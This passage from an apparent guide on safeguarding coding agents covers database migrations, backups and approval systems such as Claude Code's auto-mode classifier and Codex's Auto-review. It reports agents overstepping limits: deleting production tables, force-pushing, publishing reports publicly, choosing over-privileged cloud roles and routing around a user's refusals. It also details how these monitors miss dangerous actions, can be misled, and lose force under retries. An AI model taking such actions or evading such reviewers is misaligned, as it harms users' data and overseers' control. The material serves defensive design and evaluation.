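Madden, who writes for Prisma, argues that these are failures of database tools more than of agents. Prisma has a new version to promote and benefits from this argument, but Madden also criticises its old tool. Older versions suggested a full reset when they couldn't reconcile a database with its migrations. Some error messages included the option that would override the warning, and an agent trying to finish its task may well follow that advice. Madden attributes the loss of 87 tables in another project to this pattern and a settings file that pointed at production.

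Prisma 8 removes the reset command and the shadow database. It calculates a migration by comparing two descriptions of the database structure, without connecting to a database. It also labels each operation so that an automated check can distinguish operations that only add something from those that destroy data. Prisma checks that the database is in the expected state before each operation and checks the result afterwards.

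Each database also has a marker recording its current version, and a migration runs only on the version it was written for. Madden says this catches a wrong connection string, but it does so only if staging and production are at different versions. If both are at version 12, a migration from 12 to 13 could run on either. A team could prevent this by storing the name "production" or "staging" in each database and having the migration job check it.

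Madden accepts that no tool can stop a program that holds the production password from connecting in another way. Prisma plans a service that takes a backup immediately before each migration and runs the migration remotely, so neither the developer nor the agent needs the password. Until something like that is available, a CI job can hold the password.

### A safe order for an agent's migration

Suppose the shop wants to rename the order table's `tax` column to `sales_tax`, because it will soon record import duty as well. The agent edits the description of the table, and a migration tool generates this:

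```sql
ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN tax;
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN sales_tax numeric;
```

On an empty test database, the result looks like a successful rename. In production, these commands would erase the tax on every order. A true rename would keep the amounts, but any program still using the old name would fail. A safer migration takes longer:

1. **Test it on synthetic or masked data.** Synthetic data is invented, and masked data is real data with the identifying details replaced. The test database should include refunds, untaxed orders and very old records, and enough rows to show how long the change takes. The agent can own this database and break it freely.
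2. **Review the generated SQL.** SQL is the language that the database runs, and a sensible description can still produce a destructive command. A person should read the commands, and CI can reject any that delete a column or table.
3. **Take a backup outside the agent's reach.** A separate job should make the copy and restore it somewhere to confirm that it works.
4. **Add before removing.** The CI job adds `sales_tax` and leaves `tax` in place. The shop then releases code that writes to both columns, and the job copies the old amounts across in batches.
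5. **Verify.** The two columns should match on every order, including those that arrived during the copying. The shop can then switch its reports and checkout to the new column.
6. **Delete later.** After a few weeks without problems, a separate migration removes `tax`, with its own review and backup.

Until the last step, the shop can return to the old code without restoring the database, because the old column is still correct. This approach takes several releases instead of one and stores some duplicate data for a month. For an internal tool with 40 rows, a tested backup and a direct rename would be enough.

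Correcting the overcharged orders needs similar care to changing the table's structure. The agent can write the correction and test it on masked orders. The CI job can then save the original rows and run the correction in a transaction, a group of changes that the database keeps or discards together. If a read-only query found 312 overcharged orders but the correction would change 48,000, the job can discard the changes.

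### How much a deletion costs

The shop takes 10,000 orders a day. If it restores a lost database from a backup, the orders since that backup are missing. It also can't take new orders until the restore finishes. If a deletion is equally likely at any time and orders arrive steadily, the average number of orders affected is:

$$L = q\left(\frac{B}{2} + R\right)$$

Here $q$ is the number of orders per hour (about 417), $B$ is the number of hours between backups, and $R$ is the number of hours until the shop works again. In the worst case, the deletion comes just before the next backup and $B/2$ becomes $B$.

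| Time between backups | Time to restore | Average orders missing from the records | Worst case | Orders not taken during the restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 4 hours | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1,667 |
| 1 hour | 4 hours | 208 | 417 | 1,667 |
| 5 minutes | 4 hours | 17 | 35 | 1,667 |
| 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 17 | 35 | 208 |

Moving from daily to hourly backups saves nearly 4,800 order records on average. Backing up every five minutes saves only another 191, whereas shortening the restore to half an hour lets the shop take about 1,460 more orders. A missing record is usually worse than a missed sale, though, because the customer has paid and the shop doesn't know what to send.

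The formula works only if the most recent backup survives. When PocketOS lost the volume that held its database, it also lost access to its recent backups, and the newest copy it could use was three months old. For this shop, a copy that old would be missing about 900,000 orders.

To avoid this, the shop can keep backups in a second cloud account whose credentials aren't stored on the laptop, in CI or in the production account. A job in the second account reads the database and saves the copies, and the storage blocks deletion of any copy for, say, 30 days. The backups then remain even if the agent deletes everything in production. The second account still needs protection because it holds all the customer data. A monthly practice restore shows whether the copies work and gives a realistic value for $R$.

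Damage is harder to repair when it goes unnoticed. Suppose an agent sets the wrong tax on 312 orders and nobody notices for three days. Returning the whole database to its earlier state would undo the mistake but also discard about 30,000 good orders. The shop should instead restore the backup as a separate database and copy only the 312 correct tax amounts into the live one. This works only if the shop keeps backups for longer than it takes to notice a mistake, so it should keep some older backups even if it makes new ones frequently.

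### Working without real customer data

The safest test database contains no real data, but synthetic data includes only the unusual cases that somebody thought to add. If a bug charges tax twice only on orders that combine a gift card with an address in one county, invented orders may never reproduce it.

A read-only replica lets the agent query real orders without being able to change them, and slow queries are less likely to hold up customers. But the agent can still copy names and addresses into a ticket or a log, and whatever it reads goes to the model's provider. Replit's current arrangement involves this tradeoff, since its agent can read customers' production data. The replica can also lag slightly, so an order placed a few seconds ago may not appear.

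Masking reduces the privacy risk but makes the data less realistic. The masking program has to give each customer the same invented identity everywhere, or the agent can't match orders with refunds. Masking can also remove the data that triggers a bug. If the checkout fails on surnames with an apostrophe and masking turns O'Brien into Customer 4182, the agent won't find the bug. Masked records may still identify someone through a rare combination of postcode, date and purchase, so they need protection too.

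For most faults, the agent needs only a few columns of real data. To investigate the double tax, the shop could give it read access to each order's price, tax, discount, county and time, or just the date if that is enough, and leave out names, street addresses and payment details. If those columns don't reveal the cause, a developer can look at one complete order and describe its unusual feature to the agent, which can create test orders with the same feature.

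## Who approves an action, and how well approval works

The shop's agent may try to run several hundred commands while it works on the tax bug. Nearly all will be harmless, but one might change live orders. Credentials and sandboxes limit which commands can succeed. For the commands they don't block, the shop can add an approval gate, where an action waits until a fixed rule, a person or a second model decides whether to allow it.

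### Four ways to decide

| Approver | When the decision happens | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Before the session, for every matching action | Actions that are always safe or never acceptable | Can't tell a wanted deletion from an unwanted one |
| Person, one action at a time | Just before each action | Rare actions with an obvious effect | Attention falls as the prompts pile up |
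| Person, approving a plan | Before the work begins | Catching a misunderstood request | The plan doesn't list every command |
| Second model | Just before an action that might be risky | Long or unattended sessions | Mistakes about what the user agreed to |

Claude Code's fixed rules can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a rule that forbids an action applies even in bypass mode, which otherwise skips almost all permission prompts. A team can therefore forbid force-pushes and still let each developer choose how often the agent asks for permission. As described earlier, a script may get around these rules by producing the same effect under another name.

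With plan approval, the agent describes what it intends to do and the developer accepts the plan or sends it back. A plan for the tax bug might be to fix the function, add a test and correct the affected orders. The developer can remove the last item before the agent changes anything. But approving "correct the affected orders" doesn't determine which orders the agent's database command will match.

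### One command in auto mode

Suppose the developer writes "clean up the PR", and the agent decides to tidy the branch's history with a force-push, which could erase a colleague's commits. In auto mode, Claude Code handles the command in these steps:

1. The harness checks the rules that forbid actions or require a prompt. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* says that these take effect before any model reviews the command.
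2. Some actions then run without further review. They include file reads, searches, anything covered by a narrow allow rule, and edits inside the project folder, which the developer can inspect later in git. A force-push is none of these.
3. The harness sends the push to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block it. The classifier also reviews other shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, new sub-agents and file changes outside the project. Its first answer is a bare yes or no, and its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
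4. If the first answer is to block, the classifier considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
5. If it still blocks the push, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path, not a way around the block. It could push a new branch instead.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to asking the developer. In an unattended run, where there is nobody to ask, it ends the process.

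In the design that Anthropic described in March 2026, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removed the results of tool calls, where injected instructions would appear. A separate check scanned those results and warned the agent if they looked like an attempt to redirect it.

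Hiding the agent's explanations and tool results from the classifier makes the classifier harder to manipulate, but it also hides useful facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or guessed it. Anthropic tested a version that saw the explanations and results, and it did worse on overeager actions. Another version, which saw only the tool calls, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

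By August, Anthropic had given the classifier a few facts from outside the conversation. Before a git command that could discard work, its input now includes which changes are uncommitted. Before a push, it includes whether the destination is public, private or trusted. The classifier is never supposed to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. A developer who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

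A sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so a task the user never requested would appear fully authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task when the main agent hands it over, and reviews the sub-agent's actions again before the results come back.

### How Codex's Auto-review differs

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex runs commands without review if they stay within its sandbox's limits. The agent must request approval to go beyond those limits, for example to reach a blocked network address or edit a file outside the workspace. The Auto-review feature sends these requests to a separate reviewer agent instead of the developer, but doesn't change the sandbox's limits.

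The reviewer sees more than Claude Code's classifier. It gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. The extra context should help it work out where a job number came from, but also exposes it to persuasive explanations and injected text.

A refusal comes with a reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result indirectly. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The developer can then approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer also reviews that retry and may refuse it again.

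*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's own snapshot of 10,000 agent actions. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask in three, so a person was interrupted three times instead of 720.

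Nobody reviews what happens inside the sandbox, so an agent can erase the writable project folder without crossing a boundary that would trigger a review. The company also warns that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look ordinary.

### What the reviewers miss

Anthropic published its first results for auto mode in March. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees, and Anthropic treats these blocks as false alarms. The classifier also missed nine of 52 real overeager actions (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

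In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, it treated "clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push. Anthropic says it tried rewording the instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

The classifier's second check causes some of its misses. With the first check alone, it would have missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Users would probably return to bypass mode if the classifier blocked that many harmless actions, so the extra misses seem acceptable.

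Retries may make the risk higher than the miss rate suggests. Suppose an agent tries variations on a refused command, each with an independent 17% chance of getting through. At least one of the first three would succeed about 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that blocks one force-push will probably block the next, and the agent has instructions not to retry this way. The limit of three blocks in a row is still important because it restricts these retries.

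Auto-review refused 90.3% of OpenAI's test cases of overeager behaviour. It refused 99.3% of OpenAI's prompt-injection cases in three categories of attack, but only 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says most of the additional cases that Auto-review missed weren't serious enough to refuse. Nearly all of these cases were synthetic, so the figures can't be compared with Anthropic's 17% to decide which product is safer.

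Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also reports a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement didn't come only from memorising examples.

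### The same command with different effects

Neither product's reviewer normally watches a command run before judging it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why that matters with the command `make clean && make`, which deletes old build files and recompiles a program. A file called the Makefile determines what the command deletes, which is only the build folder in one project but the source code and git history in another. A reviewer that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

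The Caper system runs each command in a container with no network connection and records what the command does. A model then reads a short report of the changed files, attempted connections and any secrets the command read. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the container to its earlier state.

On 102 tasks that hid a harmful action inside a tool, Caper let harm through in 7.8%, while six existing systems let it through in 35.3% to 94.1%. Caper also blocked 1.0% of harmless tasks that looked identical. The comparison included auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as the classifier and another company's model as the agent, so the auto mode results don't describe the product Anthropic sells. The researchers also built this set of tasks. The gap was smaller on an existing benchmark, where Caper let harm through in 6.7% of cases and the other systems in at least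 14.8%.

A trial run before the 48,218 live files were deleted would have been useful, because its report would have listed files outside the test folder. Actions on outside services are harder to test this way. Caper can show that a command tried to contact a cloud provider, but it can't undo a deletion there, so it has to block the connection. An agent that has to update live orders needs such a connection, so it needs a different safeguard.

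### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says a later version made it the default on every plan. Anthropic argued in part that people had largely stopped reading permission prompts, a habit known as approval fatigue. Users approved 97% of individual prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March, but rejected 39% of the plans they were shown.

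The 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer concerned only with safety would approve 99.9% of all prompts. Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests in OpenAI's sample, so if a higher approval rate meant less attention, it would be less attentive than Claude Code's users.

The rejected plans don't settle the question either. People send a plan back because they dislike the design or want a smaller change, which has little to do with danger. The figure suggests that developers will read something when it's short, arrives at a natural pause and concerns the direction of the work.

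Many Claude Code users avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which skips them. About 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. According to the handbook, Claude Code starts in manual mode if a downloaded project's settings specify bypass mode, so developers have to choose bypass mode themselves.

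Sessions in bypass mode get hardly any review, so auto mode is a large improvement for them even with a classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for somebody who checks every command carefully.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August post directly compares auto mode with people. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a coding environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, then recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

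| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The post gives the totals and two of the cells, 800 and 6, and the other two cells follow by subtraction. Letting the testers stop commands as a second check would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943. A company may therefore gain very little from adding a routine human prompt after the classifier.

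The testers had weaker reasons to pay attention than most developers do, because they were working outside their own projects, with no customers or files of their own at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product, and the post doesn't give the rate at which either side would have blocked harmless commands in the study. The 13.6% is probably better read as the performance of people clicking through somebody else's work than as a general rate for human review.

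Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who clicked quickly from the start may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Auto mode's block rate didn't change with session length.

### Harm, output and the comparison with Codex

Anthropic examined real user sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session's harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

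These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary session. If the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions but 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the result. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates.

Users also chose their own modes. A developer about to work on a production database might well switch to manual approval, which would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is. The grading model could also have made mistakes, but these would explain the gap only if they differed between the two modes. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it doesn't isolate the mode's effect.

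The same problem affects the claim that auto mode users on business plans ship about 25% more pull requests. People who adopt a new mode early may already be the heaviest users, or may have tasks that suit long unattended runs. Fewer interruptions could easily raise output, but the post doesn't describe a comparison that separates these explanations. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean that more software reaches customers.

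Anthropic's comparison with Codex covers prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each against several models.

| Agent | With its automated reviewer | With permission checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% of attacks succeeded | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The first row provides almost no evidence of how well auto mode works, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. The models tested with auto-review were more vulnerable on their own, and auto-review prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The difference between the products seems to come mainly from the underlying models.

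Anthropic didn't see the test scenarios beforehand, and Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, which should, if anything, have made them harder for Claude to resist. But the test used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, without the protections in either company's own browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published. Ten attempts at one scenario are not ten independent tests, and even no successes in 72 scenarios would be compatible with about 4% of such scenarios working.

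### What developers say they do

In a survey of 203 coding-agent users by Wu and colleagues, 63% said they require approval or a warning before risky actions. But 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Developers who reviewed code carefully didn't seem to be more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else. That difference is too small to be reliable in a sample of this size. People who read code line by line may see a permission prompt as an interruption.

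Developers who knew of the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the analysis controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and see more prompts. Training that only tells developers about frightening incidents may therefore do little to change how they review.

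The survey's answers are limited because it didn't ask which actions people had approved in advance with rules. Approving a familiar test command with little review is also sensible. Only 20% said they logged or audited agent actions, so most respondents would have had trouble checking later whether their quick approvals were wise.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described abandoning review altogether when a deadline was three hours away.

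Respondents were more cautious when a request seemed riskier. About 77% said they checked more carefully when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges. Some 56% said they would never grant administrator rights, and 98% were more willing to grant read-only access. Volunteers answered both surveys, and people probably overstate how carefully they read.

In the interviews, one developer also described refusing several requests while debugging with Codex. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his intent. A refusal might mean "don't use this command" or "don't do this at all", and a yes-or-no prompt doesn't record which. Until the products offer that choice, a developer who wants to rule out an entire approach has to say so, and preferably remove the access that approach needs.

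### When people write the rules themselves

Because people tire of prompts, one alternative is to let them decide once, in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

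| How decisions were made | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model passed some actions and sent the rest to the person | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| The person set four standing rules first | 39.6% (97 of 245) | 10.9 |

The standing rules did worst because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. People could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. A person explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

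In the middle row, the model sent all seven unrequested actions to the person, and people still approved them 46% of the time. Claude Code's auto mode instead blocks an action first and involves the user only if the agent asks or keeps getting blocked. Yan's result supports blocking first for clearly harmful actions, because a warning that arrives as one more prompt may not stop people from approving them.

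Participants knew that the day was simulated, and some of the seven actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Later recruits all went into the standing-rules group, although the result was similar among participants assigned at random. The gap between standing rules and approving every action was statistically reliable, but the gap between standing rules and the model's review was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

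People approving every action stopped about 60% of the bad ones in Yan's study and 14% in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks and participants differed too much for an exact comparison, but the conditions suggest some reasons for the gap. Yan's participants saw 18 requests in plain language, more than a third of them out of bounds, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of routine ones. Human approval appears to work better when requests are few and readable, and many of them should be refused.

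### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

Suppose the shop's agents take 10,000 actions over several weeks and 10 are dangerous. With $N$ actions, $D$ of them dangerous, a reviewer that misses a share $m$ of the dangerous ones and blocks a share $f$ of the harmless ones gives:

$$\text{misses} = mD \qquad \text{false blocks} = f(N-D)$$

| Reviewer | Source of the rates | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
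|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None needed | 10 | 0 |
| Fixed rules | Assumption: they match 4 dangerous and 20 harmless actions | 6 | 20 |
| Person clicking through prompts | Anthropic's testers, and the 3% of prompts that real users reject | 8.6 | About 300 |
| Person reading a few plain requests | Yan's participants who approved every action | 4.0 | About 590 |
| Auto mode, March results | 17% missed, 0.4% false blocks | 1.7 | 40 |
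| Auto mode, August experiment | 11% missed, with March's false blocks | 1.1 | 40 |
| Auto-review, if all 10 cross the sandbox boundary | OpenAI's tests, with 720 actions reviewed | 1.0 | 6 |
| Auto-review, if 5 happen inside the sandbox | The same | 5.5 | 6 |

The table assumes that the shop's dangerous actions are as easy to spot as those in each test, and that the agent tries each one only once. The tests used different actions, so small differences between rows aren't meaningful. Some of the 300 harmless actions that people reject are probably ones they didn't want. The row for Yan's participants is optimistic because nobody stays that attentive for 10,000 prompts, which would take about 14 hours at five seconds each.

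Plan approval has no row because nobody has measured how often a plan reveals a dangerous action. If plans revealed two of the ten dangerous actions and people rejected those at the usual rate of 39%, plan approval would stop fewer than one. It is still useful for catching misunderstandings, which were the most common reason the 203 developers intervened. About 65% stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way, and 34% when it was about to run a risky command.

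Auto mode would block about 49 actions in this example, and roughly four out of five of those blocks would be mistakes. That is tolerable when the agent can find another way to proceed by itself. It would be much worse if a person had to respond to every block, because they would soon learn that most blocks are mistakes.

The sandbox could matter more than the choice of reviewer. Auto-review's misses rise from one to more than five if half of the dangerous actions happen where it doesn't review them, which is another reason to keep the writable folders small and backed up.

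### The few actions that deserve a person's attention

A pause for a human decision is worthwhile when:

$$q\,h\,L > t$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the action is harmful, $h$ is the chance that the person would stop a harmful action, $L$ is the loss in working time, and $t$ is the time a proper decision takes. In the August version of the example, about one in 9,000 of the actions remaining after auto mode is dangerous. If a careful decision takes two minutes and the person stops 60% of bad actions, pausing to review an ordinary command is worthwhile only if a mistake would lose at least about 500 hours of work.

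For a kind of action that goes wrong one time in 50, the threshold falls to less than three hours. But if the person is tired and stops only 5% of the bad actions, it rises to 33 hours. Unnecessary prompts can therefore make the necessary ones less effective, which is a good reason to ask about very few actions.

Anthropic describes three near misses from its own offices, all of which auto mode blocked. In one, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. Anthropic selected these examples and doesn't list what auto mode missed over the same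 period, so they are better evidence of the dangers than of how well auto mode protects against them.

All three actions had effects beyond the agent's own copy of the project, and at least two would have been hard to reverse. The user hadn't asked for any of them. For the shop, those criteria leave a short list:

| Action | What the person should see before deciding |
|---|---|
| Deleting or overwriting live data or its backups | The exact database, the number of rows, and the latest copy that someone has restored successfully |
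| Giving a person or program more access | The role requested beside the access the task needs, and when it expires |
| Publishing code or data, or sending it somewhere new | The destination, who can read it, and the files involved |
| Releasing a production change that the shop can't quickly reverse | The tested version or saved plan, and what it will replace |
| Turning off a protection, such as deletion protection or logging | The reason, and who will turn it back on |

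This list leaves out pushes to the agent's own branch, test runs, package downloads in a sandbox and restarts in staging. A classifier or a fixed rule can handle those, and the team can undo most mistakes. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure even when auto mode is on.

If 20 of the shop's 10,000 actions are on the list, deciding on them carefully takes 40 minutes in total. A second person should decide on the most damaging actions, as Amazon now requires for production access.

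Approval should also happen where the agent can't skip it. A prompt in the developer's terminal disappears if the developer switches to bypass mode, but a CI job that holds the credential for updating live orders can still wait for approval.
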